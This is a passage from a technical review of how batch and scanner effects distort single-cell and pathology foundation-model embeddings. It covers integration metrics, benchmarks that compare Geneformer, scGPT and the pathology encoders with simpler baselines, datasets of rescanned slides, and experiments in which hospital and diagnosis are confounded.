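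An embedding can easily get a good batch score by destroying the biology. The review *Omics data integration in computational biology* points out that projecting every dataset onto a single point would mix the batches perfectly. Giving each cell a random position has the same effect and is easier to score. The table compares three hypothetical embeddings of two cell types from two laboratories, with equal numbers of cells in all four combinations. Where groups are separate, they are compact and equally far apart.

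| Embedding | Batch LISI | kBET | Batch silhouette | Cell-type LISI | Cell-type silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 1 | about 0.95 | about 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two groups, one per cell type | 1 | about 0.95 | about 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Four groups, one per type and laboratory | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 1 | about 0.75 |

The batch scores cannot distinguish the useless embedding in the first row from the ideal one in the second. Benchmarks therefore report batch and biology scores together. Luecken and colleagues combine the two, weighting batch removal at 40% and biology at 60%. A method that came first on every batch measure and last on every biology measure would still score 0.4 out of 1, so readers need the two separate scores as well as the combined one.

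Their benchmark covered 16 correction methods and over 1.2 million cells. On the harder tasks, methods that mixed batches more thoroughly tended to remove more of the biological variation. scVI was among the best on complex data, and Harmony did well on simpler tasks.

### Geneformer and scGPT against simpler methods

*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of foundation models, and it examined Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by expression and was pretrained on 27.4 million human cells. scGPT sorts a cell's expression values into 50 bins, and its largest version was pretrained on 33 million cells. Neither model receives batch labels, so any resistance to batch effects must come from the variety of the pretraining data.

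The researchers compared the frozen embeddings with HVG, Harmony and scVI on five human datasets: one of the pancreas, two of blood cells, one of immune cells from many tissues (Immune), and one of many organs (Tabula Sapiens). Their biology score averaged the cell-type silhouette with two measures of how well clusters match known cell types, normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Both are 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated groupings. Their batch score averaged the batch silhouette with a measure of how much of the embedding's variation batch explains, relative to the original data.

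Both foundation models did worse overall on the biology measures than all three simpler methods. scGPT came first on the smaller blood dataset (12,000 cells) but scored below Harmony and scVI on the other four datasets. HVG ranked above both foundation models on every biology measure.

Pretraining did help scGPT, as versions pretrained on kidney cells, blood cells or the full collection all had higher median scores than one with random weights. But the version pretrained on all 33 million cells did slightly worse than the one pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, even on other tissues.

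Geneformer and scGPT did no better at batch mixing. The pancreas data came from five sources that used different techniques. Both models could mix experiments done with the same technique but generally failed across techniques. In a two-dimensional plot, Geneformer's embeddings grouped mainly by batch and showed little separation by cell type, while scGPT's separated cell types somewhat but were still structured by batch. Across all the datasets, batch explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original gene counts.

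Harmony and scVI had better batch scores than scGPT on the pancreas and blood datasets, where the batches differed only technically. scGPT scored higher than at least one of them on both the Immune and Tabula Sapiens datasets, but both were part of its pretraining data, which may explain its advantage. Part of the pancreas dataset was also in Geneformer's pretraining data, but removing that part did not change the results. Neither model consistently beat the simpler methods on data used in its pretraining.

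Kedzierska and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned their pretraining task. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the average expression bin for every gene and had a larger error than a baseline that always predicts the mean. Using the embedding improved its predictions only slightly. A model that has not learned how genes vary together has little basis for separating cell types from technical noise.

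The comparison favours Harmony and scVI in one respect, because both were fitted to each test dataset and given every cell's batch label. Kedzierska and colleagues defend this as realistic, since a laboratory usually has the resources to train a small model on its own data. HVG is the stricter control because it uses neither pretraining nor a correction step.

### Why uncorrected genes had the best batch score

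HVG had the best batch scores on every dataset, although it does not correct for batch effects. Kedzierska and colleagues attribute this surprising result to the number of dimensions. They calculated the scores on all 2,000 genes, whereas the plots in which Harmony and scVI looked better showed only two dimensions.

A hypothetical case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each of 2,000 genes varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 within a batch, and every gene's average differs by 0.2 between two batches. Two cells from the same batch are typically √4,000 ≈ 63.2 apart, and two from different batches √(4,000 + 2,000 × 0.2²) ≈ 63.9. Because random variation accounts for nearly all of both distances, the silhouette is only about 0.01, which gives a nearly perfect batch score of 0.99. Yet a linear probe that adds up all the genes would identify the batch more than 99.99% of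 the time, because the average totals for the two batches differ by 400 and the totals have a standard deviation of only 45 within each batch.

The silhouette has a second flaw, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) describe in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*. It compares a cell only with the nearest other batch. Imagine four batches of a single cell type in two pairs. The average distance is 1 within a pair and 10 between pairs. For every cell, both a and b are 1, so the batch score is a perfect 1 even though the pairs are far apart. Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose averaging over all the other batches instead. This makes b = (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7 and lowers the score to 1 − 6/7, or 0.14. (Their version also measures distance by angle.)

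On real data from the Human Breast Cell Atlas, the usual batch silhouette ranked the embeddings in reverse order, with the worst first. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in the Nature journals alone that used silhouettes to judge batch removal. They recommend either their corrected silhouette or LISI calculated within cell types, together with a measure of preserved biology such as ARI.

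This flaw matters for the pancreas result because the silhouette fails to detect when embeddings mix batches within a technique but not between techniques. The published batch scores for Geneformer and scGPT may therefore have been too high. Harmony and scVI ranked above both foundation models whether the scores used all dimensions or two, so the main conclusion does not depend on HVG's odd first place.

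### Benchmarks from 2026

Geneformer and scGPT were early models, and later ones might do better. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, tested 13 foundation models on 13 datasets. Six of the datasets appeared after October 2025, too late to be in any model's pretraining data. The baseline was HVG followed by principal component analysis (PCA), which reduced the 2,000 genes to 50 numbers and used no batch labels.

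This baseline came second overall, behind SCimilarity, a comparatively simple network that, unlike most of the other models, is not a transformer. On a stomach dataset with 20 cell types and four batches, SCimilarity's clusters matched the known types with an ARI of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for PCA and about 0.57 for the next best models. Three models (scCello, UCE and SCimilarity) had better kBET scores than PCA, so pretraining can reduce batch effects to some extent. Hou and colleagues still consider zero-shot embeddings generally insufficient for correcting batch effects. They also set aside models whose embeddings were so poor that the batches looked mixed "by construction", like the random positions in the table.

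The same benchmark shows that a model can be useful without removing batch effects. Given one labelled cell from each of five types, a simple classifier using raw gene expression averaged 54% accuracy, and several foundation models did consistently better. With five labelled cells per type, the raw-expression classifier reached 88%, and most of the foundation models' advantage disappeared.

Hou and colleagues did not include Harmony or scVI, which are harder to beat at removing batch effects. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, also from 2026, included Harmony and another specialised method, ResPAN. Both outperformed all eight foundation models used zero-shot, including SCimilarity and UCE.

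*Benchmarking single-cell foundation models for real-world RNA-seq data integration*, from April 2026, is the largest test under commercial conditions. It compared five foundation models with Harmony and scVI on over 1.5 million cells from clinical and preclinical samples of the kind that drug companies analyse. Fine-tuning improved the removal of technical differences, and the best foundation model was a version of scGPT that had been further pretrained and then fine-tuned. But scVI ranked first overall, and it was also most often among the methods that no other method matched on every measure.

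*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison in which scGPT performed very poorly zero-shot but was among the best methods after fine-tuning that took account of the batches. The improvement cannot be credited to pretraining alone, because fine-tuning gave the model the same information about batches that Harmony and scVI use.

Extra pretraining without that information is less reliable. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) briefly continued pretraining three models on bone marrow cells from several sites and technologies. Agreement with the known cell types, measured by NMI, rose from 0.63 to 0.66 for scGPT-spatial but fell from 0.69 to 0.66 for CellPLM. They did not measure batch mixing.

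*BioLLM*, which presents a framework for running and comparing these models, reports the more favourable result that scGPT performs robustly even zero-shot. However, this result ranks scGPT against other foundation models, such as Geneformer and scBERT, so scGPT could lead that group and still do worse than scVI.

### Newer models that claim better integration

Researchers reported progress with two models in September 2026. *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents scKITE, which learns from gene expression, written descriptions of cells and information about which genes regulate others. Its pretraining set has only 179,067 profiles. Across four datasets with 2 to 18 batches each, adding the descriptions and regulatory information raised the average biology score from 0.338 to 0.474 and the batch score from 0.836 to 0.938. Descriptions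 of cell type plausibly help because they are the same whichever laboratory processed the cell.

scKITE also scored higher than Geneformer, by 6.5% on biology and 4.2% on batch mixing. But the integration test compared it only with other foundation models and not with Harmony or scVI, and half of the batch score is the silhouette that Rautenstrauch and Ohler advise against.

*scTrilemma* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger test for leakage. Its model, also called scTrilemma, was trained on 62.6 million cells from a public collection as it stood in January 2025, then tested on 30.4 million cells from 89 datasets that first appeared in the November release. The model is related to scVI. It uses the average expression of each donor's cells to shape the training penalty on the embedding, but does not give that average to the encoder. Oh and colleagues report that it outperformed scVI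 and four foundation models at preserving cell identity, limiting the influence of unwanted context and retaining detail about individual genes.

They could also remove more context from the embedding with almost no loss on the other two goals, which implies that some context had remained. The test allowed no training on the new datasets, so it does not show whether scTrilemma would beat scVI when scVI is fitted to the data in the usual way.

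### What simple baselines add to the pathology tests

Most of the pathology studies described so far compare encoders with one another. This can show which encoder is least affected by batch, but not whether pretraining reduced the batch effect. Single-cell studies can test this because gene counts are already a meaningful description of a cell, so the batch effect can be measured before and after encoding. If batch explains more of the variation after encoding than before, as it does with Geneformer, the encoder has made the batch effect worse.

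The closest equivalent in pathology is the control model trained on photographs that Grisi and colleagues used. Raw pixels are not a comparable starting point, since two patches of the same tissue can differ at every pixel. A network with random weights, like the untrained scGPT, would be another option that needs no training.

Laboratories nearly always know which batch a sample belongs to, so instead of a foundation model they can use a quick correction that relies on batch labels, such as Harmony or scVI. Pathologists can apply similar corrections to image embeddings, including ComBat, an older method from gene-expression research. The single-cell results suggest that pretraining has not yet made such corrections unnecessary.

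The simple methods also have faults. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* measures how much eight widely used methods alter the data and finds that they are often poorly calibrated. A correction that uses only the batch labels can remove any difference between batches, technical or not.

### When a batch is also a biological group

Batches often contain different proportions of cell types, and a simple mixing score then penalises a correct embedding. Suppose that 80% of the cells from laboratory 1 are T cells and 20% are B cells, that laboratory 2 has the reverse, and that both supply the same number of cells. In an ideal embedding, four fifths of a T cell's neighbours come from laboratory 1. Batch LISI is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47, which rescales to 0.47 out of 1, although the embedding contains no technical trace. Testing T cells and B cells separately avoids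 this, because kBET then compares each T cell's neighbourhood with the 80/20 split among all T cells, and the two match. In the terms used earlier, this checks for conditional independence given cell type, rather than the marginal independence that the simple score measures.

The second test depends on the quality of the cell-type labels. Luecken and colleagues describe lung datasets in which some samples came from the airways and others from the parenchyma, the tissue where gas exchange takes place. Endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels, function differently in the two places. Seurat v3 and BBKNN merged the endothelial cells from both locations, while Scanorama kept them apart. If the labels say only "endothelial", a score for mixing within cell types will be higher for the merged cells, even though keeping them apart preserves a real difference.

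Detailed labels can prevent this loss if someone has already recognised the difference. scGen, which uses cell-type labels during correction, tended to remove biological differences that coincided with the batches when the labels did not record them. Some states of neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, each occurred in only one batch. When the labels distinguished these states, only scGen and scANVI, a version of scVI that also uses labels, preserved them.

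The same difference can be noise in one study and the subject of another. Oh and colleagues give the example of variation between donors, which gets in the way when biologists match cell types across studies but is what they want to measure when they compare patients. A single fixed embedding cannot both discard donor differences for the first purpose and keep them for the second. For especially strong batch effects, Luecken and colleagues suggest that it may be better to leave the data uncorrected and account for the batch in the statistical model used for each analysis.

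## The same tissue on different scanners and stains

Pathologists can scan the same glass slide on multiple scanners. The patient, section and stain stay the same, so any systematic change in the embedding comes from the scanner. This makes rescanning the cleanest test of counterfactual invariance to the scanner. Biologists cannot sequence the same cell in two laboratories, because sequencing destroys it.

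Pairing also reveals effects that an ordinary comparison misses. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and embedded patches with a network trained on everyday photographs. When they plotted all the embeddings together, the scanners overlapped heavily. When they plotted how far each patch's embedding had moved from that of the same patch on a reference scanner, the scanners separated clearly. Differences between tissues had masked the scanner effect in the first plot, so overlapping groups in such a plot are weak evidence of invariance.

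### Lining up two images

Before comparing two scans, researchers have to find the same piece of tissue in both, a step called registration. *UWarp* (Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues, 2025) begins with a rough alignment at low magnification. It picks landmarks across the tissue, matches the area around each one at increasing magnification, and discards those that match poorly. It then fits one transformation that shifts, rotates, stretches and skews the whole image, and adds small local corrections where the tissue has folded or the scanner has stitched its pictures together imperfectly. The median error was below 4 pixels, less than a thousandth of a millimetre and far smaller than a cell nucleus.

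Comparing stains is harder, because a section already stained with H&E cannot normally be stained again. Laboratories therefore cut consecutive sections from the same block and stain each one differently. Each section is a few micrometres thick, about as thick as a nucleus, so the next one shows the same glands and layers but not exactly the same cells. One exception is *HyReCo*, a Dutch collection described in *From traditional to deep learning approaches in whole slide image registration*, which includes slides that the laboratory restained.

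### PLISM and SCORPION

The main dataset that varies both stain and scanner is PLISM, which Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. They used tissue microarrays, which are slides that hold small samples from many blocks, in this case 46 types of human tissue. They stained 13 of these slides with 13 H&E protocols and scanned each slide on seven scanners, which gave 91 whole-slide images. (A second part of the dataset adds pictures taken through a microscope with six smartphones.)

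Ochi and colleagues chose the protocols from 64 candidates to cover a wide range of colours. For each of six haematoxylin solutions, they took the protocol with the strongest colour contrast between haematoxylin and eosin and the one with the weakest, then added their laboratory's routine stain. Two of the 13 protocols leave the slide in haematoxylin for about 24 hours, which is impractical in a clinic. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* drops both as unrealistically intense. The seven scanners come from only three manufacturers, with four Hamamatsu models and two Leica models. All the tissue came from one hospital in Tokyo.

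The median distance between matching landmarks in PLISM's serial sections was 43 µm, about a third of the width of an image (512 pixels, or roughly 113 to 134 µm). Studies of foundation models mostly use a later version that other researchers registered again. Its error may be smaller, but even perfect registration could not make the cells match, because each section is a different slice of the tissue.

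SCORPION, the dataset that Ryu and colleagues built, varies only the scanner. They scanned the 48 slides on five scanners from four manufacturers and took ten regions, each 0.8 mm across, from every slide, which gave 480 matched regions and 2,400 patches. Ryu and colleagues recommend measuring a model's consistency for each of the ten pairs of scanners and reporting both the average and the worst pair. They trained a conventional network to outline cancer and compared its outlines of the same region on different scanners. On a scale where 100 means identical outlines, the average was 84.9 and the worst pair scored 75.6.

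Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used SCORPION to examine two frozen pathology encoders. Subtracting the scanner's average shift reduced the average distance between paired embeddings by 39% for one encoder and 21% for the other. If the scanner moved every embedding by the same amount, subtraction would have brought the pairs together, so part of its effect must depend on the tissue. In a model that predicts how breast cancers will respond to treatment, Schieb and colleagues similarly found that the variation in predictions between scanners was strongly correlated with how densely tissue filled the patch.

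### Fourteen encoders on five scanners

The fullest study of rescanned slides is *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026). The team used 384 breast cancer slides, each from a different patient diagnosed at a Stockholm hospital in 2015, and scanned every slide on five machines: two Grundium models, a Philips, and two Hamamatsus of the same model. The two Hamamatsus serve as a control, because an encoder's output should barely differ between them.

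They ran the resulting 1,920 images through 14 frozen encoders, 13 of them trained on pathology and one, a ResNet, on photographs. To represent a slide, they averaged the embeddings of its patches. They then calculated five measures:

- the cosine distance between two scans of the same slide;
- the match rate, or how often a slide's nearest neighbour among the 384 scans from another machine is the same slide;
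- the Mantel correlation, which compares the distances between all pairs of patients on one scanner with the same distances on another;
- each patient's average distance to the other patients on the same scanner;
- the share of a patient's nearest neighbours that stay the same on all five scanners.

Most of the encoders trained on images alone produced separate clusters for different scanners. Between the smaller Grundium and the Philips, the match rate was 81.8% for CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% for Phikon-v2. Guessing would be right about once in 384 attempts, so Phikon-v2 retained much information about the individual tumour, but for three in four patients another patient's slide was closer than their own. Match rates between the two Hamamatsu scanners were nearly perfect for every encoder, although Virchow's embeddings still separated the two slightly.

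The ResNet trained on photographs was among the best encoders when judged only by the distance between two scans, but it ranked near the bottom on match rate and Mantel correlation. The fourth measure showed that its embeddings of different patients were also very close together, so a short distance between two scans meant little. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 did well on all the comparisons between scanners. They learned from images paired with text, but their training images were also more varied, and Thiringer and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

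Larger and newer encoders were not reliably better. UNI2-h did not consistently improve on UNI, nor did H-Optimus-1 on H-Optimus-0. Virchow2 was among the worst at keeping the same neighbours across scanners, although it has one of the highest scores on the PathoROB robustness index. Both results can be right because the index mostly compares the effect of the hospital with large biological differences, such as tumour against normal tissue. The Stockholm slides all show breast cancer, so a much smaller scanner effect is enough to change which patients are neighbours.

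### The same ranking with different probabilities

Thiringer and colleagues next trained classifiers for five tasks on breast cancer slides from TCGA and applied them to all five sets of Stockholm scans. Three of the tasks were to predict whether a tumour was positive for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor or the protein HER2, which help doctors choose treatment. The other two were to separate grade 1 tumours from grade 3 and to distinguish all three grades. They trained each classifier ten times on different random splits of the TCGA data.

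AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, but in the grading tasks most encoders scored lower on images from the Grundium, which scans at half the magnification of the others. The UNI and H-Optimus encoders were among the most accurate, while CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini, the steadiest in the embedding tests, were not.

The classes assigned to individual patients changed more. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement between the five scans with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when every patient gets the same class on all scanners and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor. For most pairs of scanners, one scanner also tended to give systematically higher predicted probabilities than the other for the same slides, even when the order of the patients barely changed.

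AUROC can stay the same while decisions change. Suppose a classifier sorts 300 patients into three groups of 100, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated on scanner A. On scanner B, its predicted odds of a high-grade tumour are one third as high for every patient.

| Group | Patients with a high-grade tumour | Probability on scanner A | Probability on scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
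| 2 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The model ranks the patients in the same order on both scanners, so AUROC is 0.82 on both. Suppose the clinic refers everyone with a predicted probability above 0.5 for further treatment. On scanner A, this includes groups 1 and 2 and finds 150 of the 170 high-grade tumours, or 88%. On scanner B, it includes only group 1 and finds 90, or 53%. Unnecessary referrals also fall from 50 to 10, but nobody decided to accept more missed tumours in exchange.

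In this example, lowering the threshold on scanner B to 0.25 would restore the same decisions. A laboratory would need paired scans or patients with known diagnoses to find the right value, and no single threshold would work if the scanner also changed the patients' ranking.

Thiringer and colleagues compared the probabilities with each other rather than with the patients' true diagnoses, so their plots cannot show which scanner gives the better calibrated result. But if a classifier gives the same patients a different average probability on two scanners, at most one of those averages can match the true rate. The comparison therefore shows that calibration on one scanner does not carry over to the other.

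### Other evidence on predictions

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found similar instability in lung cancer. They scanned 323 specimens on six scanners and used five encoders to predict mutations in the gene EGFR. AUROC on the 224 test specimens was between 0.73 and 0.82. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a specimen's scores divided by the size of the average score. This ratio was between 0.32 and 0.45 across scanners, and between 0.12 and 0.17 when they changed only the magnification on one scanner.

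The ratio can exaggerate the practical effect. The scores are log-odds, which are zero when the model gives a probability of 50%, so dividing the standard deviation by an average near zero gives a large ratio. If a patient's scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 0.5, although the probability typically varies only between about 0.52 and 0.57. The comparison with magnification is more informative, because it uses the same ratio for both changes.

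Plots alone can be misleading about scanner effects. UNI was the only one of the five encoders whose embeddings did not visibly cluster by scanner in Carloni and colleagues' plots, but its ratio of 0.40 was in the middle of the range.

Results from prostate cancer are more reassuring. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compares predictions for the same slides on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium scanners. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most differences were of a single grade. Agreement (weighted kappa) averaged 0.905 for a model using UNI and 0.929 for one using Virchow2. This version of kappa gives little weight to one-grade disagreements, so its values are higher than those from the version Thiringer and colleagues used. Still, a scanner-sensitive encoder can evidently support fairly consistent diagnoses when the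 classifier built on it uses a strong biological signal.

### Finding the same tile on another slide

PLISM allows a stricter test of the embedding, in which an encoder must match a small tile of tissue to the same tissue after the scanner or stain has changed. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports the results for seven encoders before any fine-tuning. For each of 256 tiles from one image, the test picks the most similar of the 256 tiles at the same places in a second image. The match is correct if both tiles come from the same place, so guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. The rates are averages over 73 pairs of images that differ only in scanner and 171 that differ only in stain.

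| Unmodified encoder | Correct tile found across scanners | Correct tile found across stains |
|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.978 | 0.830 |
| UNI2-h | 0.939 | 0.761 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.868 | 0.682 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.858 | 0.696 |
| Virchow2 | 0.854 | 0.696 |
| Virchow | 0.758 | 0.597 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.752 | 0.560 |

Every encoder did worse across stains than across scanners, but not all of the gap can be attributed to staining. Images from different scanners show the same physical section, whereas images with different stains show different sections and therefore different cells. The 13 sections form 78 pairs, of which at most 12 can be direct neighbours, so most comparisons are between sections that are not adjacent. Comparing two sections with the same stain would show how much of the loss comes from the change of cells, but PLISM has only one section for each stain. The rates across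 stains are therefore a lower bound on these encoders' robustness to staining.

The test across scanners, by contrast, is rather easy because all 256 candidates come from the same scanner. If the scanner moved every embedding in the same direction, the right tile could still be the closest candidate, and the encoder would score well despite a strong scanner signature.

Filiot, Dop and colleagues set a harder task with the same dataset in *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*. They compared each tile with all the other tiles from both slides, over 32,000 in total, and counted a success if the matching tile was among the ten closest. Tiles from the query's own slide share its scanner and stain, so they can rank above the matching tile. Phikon-v2's median success rate across scanners was 6%, whereas it had found 85.8% of tiles in the easier test,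 which excluded tiles from the query's own slide. The larger number of candidates also makes this task harder, but H-Optimus-0 still succeeded 74% of the time.

### A smaller encoder that changes less

Filiot and colleagues designed their test to evaluate H0-mini, an encoder with 86 million parameters that they distilled from H-Optimus-0, which has 1.1 billion. Distillation works like the self-distillation used in pretraining, except that the teacher is a larger, already trained encoder. They trained H0-mini on 43 million tiles from 6,093 TCGA slides.

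| Encoder | Cosine similarity across scanners | Success across scanners | Success across stains | Success across both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | 0.92 | 86% | 32% | 18% |
| H-Optimus-0 (its teacher) | 0.85 | 74% | 33% | 17% |
| CONCH | 0.93 | 75% | 24% | 16% |
| Virchow2 | 0.88 | 61% | 31% | 16% |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| PLIP | 0.92 | 5% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.72 | 6% | 3% | 0.3% |

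H0-mini was clearly better than its teacher across scanners, but no better across stains. PLIP had the same problem as the ResNet. Its embeddings of two scans of the same tile were as similar as H0-mini's, but its embeddings of many different tiles were just as similar, and it almost never found the matching tile.

The improvement carried over to predictions. Filiot and colleagues used pairs of consecutive sections from breast tumours at two French cancer centres. Each section in a pair had a different stain and, in some comparisons, was scanned on a different scanner. They averaged the patch embeddings for each slide and trained a linear classifier on these averages. They then compared the predictions for the same tumours using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 only if the two sets of predictions are identical, whereas an ordinary correlation can be perfect even when one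 set is consistently higher.

H0-mini and its teacher differed much more in concordance than in AUROC, so comparing them on AUROC alone would have missed most of the difference. For the progesterone receptor at one centre, AUROC was 0.87 with H0-mini and 0.88 with its teacher, while concordance was 0.78 with H0-mini and 0.63 with its teacher. For inherited BRCA mutations at the other centre, AUROC was 0.69 with H0-mini and 0.66 with its teacher, while concordance was 0.92 and 0.42.

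Many of the researchers hold stock in the companies that developed H0-mini, so results from others are valuable. *DistillPath* (Kaspar, 2026) used a different selection of 8,139 PLISM tiles, and H0-mini still had the highest combined score of the existing encoders tested. The right tile was among H0-mini's five closest 79.8% of the time across scanners and 22.4% across stains. Thiringer and colleagues also found that H0-mini preserved the distances between patients better than any other encoder and usually gave more consistent classes than its teacher. However, its predicted probabilities still shifted between scanners. For example, its probability of a grade 3 tumour changed more than CONCHv1.5's between a Hamamatsu scanner and the smaller Grundium.

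### What a rescanned slide cannot reveal

Whatever the two images share cancels out when we compare them. This is the design's strength, but it also means that a perfect result would not rule out other batch effects. As Hou and Huang note, rescanning finished slides does not test how an encoder responds to separate staining, sectioning or slide preparation. If a laboratory cuts thick sections or leaves folds in the tissue, the same faults will appear in every scan.

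Rescanning also holds fixation constant, so comparing two scans of one slide can't show whether the embeddings contain information about fixation. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a classifier that uses UNI embeddings to predict how a slide's tissue was fixed. Its AUROC was 0.94 on slides from its own institution and 0.88 on TCGA, so the embeddings do contain this information. On slides from two hospitals that used other makes of scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.72. The effects of fixation and scanning can therefore interact in practice, and a study that varies only one of them will miss this.

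PLISM varies the stain as well, but its tissue all comes from one hospital. The Stockholm slides also come from a single hospital, so neither dataset can show how an encoder responds to a different mix of patients or to the many differences between hospitals. Apart from the two Hamamatsus in Stockholm, these datasets generally have only one machine of each scanner model, so they cannot separate the effect of the scanner model from the settings and condition of a particular machine.

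The prediction results depend on the classifier as well as the encoder. Thiringer and colleagues trained theirs on TCGA slides from many institutions, without deliberately linking the scanner to the diagnosis. If the two had been confounded in the training data, as in the two-coordinate example, rescanning a slide could have changed its prediction much more.

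## Training on data where hospital and diagnosis are correlated

The two-coordinate example showed that a classifier does not necessarily use a hospital signature that a probe can easily detect. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that even when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the data, the classifier may not use that correlation. Researchers can test directly whether a classifier relies on the hospital signature by creating the correlation themselves in the training data.

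Researchers freeze an encoder and build several training sets of the same size, which differ only in how strongly the hospital predicts the diagnosis. They train the same type of classifier on each set, then test every classifier on the same samples, in which the correlation is absent or reversed. If accuracy falls as the correlation in the training data grows, neither the encoder nor the amount of data can explain the drop, because both stayed the same.

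### Cramér's V

Most of these studies describe the correlation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (hospital and diagnosis are independent) to 1 (the strongest possible association). The calculation compares the observed count O in each cell of a table with the count E that independence would give:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (M × m))

Here M is the total number of samples. The number m is one less than the number of diagnoses or of hospitals, whichever is smaller. This table is one of the training sets that Kömen and colleagues used in 2024:

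| Hospital | Normal patches | Tumour patches |
|---|---|---|
| Radboud | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Utrecht | 12,500 | 2,500 |

Each hospital supplies half of the patches and half of all patches show tumour, so each cell would hold 7,500 patches if hospital and diagnosis were independent. Each actual count differs from 7,500 by 5,000, so χ² = 4 × 5,000²/7,500 ≈ 13,333. With 30,000 patches and m = 1, V is √(13,333/30,000), or about 0.67. When two hospitals are equally large and half the samples are tumours, V equals the difference between the hospitals' tumour shares, here 83% minus 17%. The 80/20 hospitals from earlier have a V of 0.6.

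V is harder to interpret when a disease is rare. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of samples and only 5% of all samples are cancers. Even if every cancer came from the same hospital, V would be just 0.23, because most of that hospital's samples would still be normal. V can therefore be low even when the hospital is very informative about the disease.

### Tumour patches from two hospitals

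Kömen and colleagues chose 14 CAMELYON16 slides from each of the two hospitals, half with tumour and half without, and took 2,500 patches from each slide. They built four training sets of 30,000 patches. The share of tumour among Radboud's patches was 50%, 67%, 83% and 100% in the four sets, and Utrecht's patches had the opposite mix, so V was 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The test set always had the reverse pairing, with 5,000 normal patches from Radboud and 5,000 tumour patches from Utrecht.

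The study trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from each of nine encoders and chose the best version of each classifier using validation patches with the same correlation between hospital and diagnosis as the training patches. A team unaware of the problem would do the same, and its validation results would not reveal it.

Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training and considerably lower at a V of 0.67. When each hospital supplied only one class, it fell below chance, to between 20% and 50% or lower depending on the encoder. This is more informative than a fall to 50% would have been, because a classifier that is wrong most of the time must be relying on a cue whose link to diagnosis is reversed in the test data. If it only failed to recognise tumours from Utrecht because it had seen none in training, we would expect it to do little worse than guessing.

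Newer encoders such as Virchow and UNI were somewhat more accurate and more stable than older ones such as Ciga, especially at the two intermediate levels of correlation. Kömen and colleagues do not establish why, but the two-coordinate model from earlier produces the same pattern. With biology means of ±1, the best classifier for the training data gets 84%, 74%, 58% and 0.6% of reversed cases right at the four levels. With means of ±2, it gets 98%, 97%, 94% and 8% right.

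The experiment is small, since its 10,000 test patches come from only four slides. All nine encoders were tested on these slides. The five repetitions also reused them, so the reported spread reflects chance in training but not in the choice of patients. Kömen and colleagues note that these datasets are known for stark batch effects.

### Measuring the loss fairly

The PathoROB benchmark includes a larger version of the test. Kömen and colleagues report that encoders with poor robustness can cause major diagnostic errors. More robust encoders and corrections applied afterwards made these errors considerably less likely but did not eliminate them.

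Grisi and colleagues reproduced PathoROB's procedure with their 20 pathology encoders. They trained logistic regression classifiers at levels of V from 0 to 1, keeping the number of samples from each class and each hospital constant. They tested every classifier on a balanced "in domain" set of patches from the training hospitals and an "out of domain" set from other hospitals. They repeated the training and testing with 20 different samplings.

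A classifier that relies entirely on the hospital gets every case that fits the training pattern right and every reversed case wrong. With two classes, it scores 50% on a balanced test and 0% on a fully reversed one. A fall to 55% on PathoROB's balanced test can therefore be as serious as a fall to 10% on the 2024 experiment's reversed test.

PathoROB's summary score is the average performance drop. For each level of V above zero, it divides the accuracy by the accuracy at V = 0 and subtracts 1, then averages the results. Grisi and colleagues show how this can mislead. A weak encoder can seem robust because its accuracy starts close to chance and has little room to fall. For example, a classifier that falls from 60% to 50% and one that falls from 95% to 79.2% have both dropped by 16.7%. But with two classes, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the first classifier has lost all of its advantage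 over guessing and the second has lost about a third.

Their alternative divides the loss by the accuracy above chance that was available to begin with. If a(V) is the accuracy after training at level V, the normalised change is
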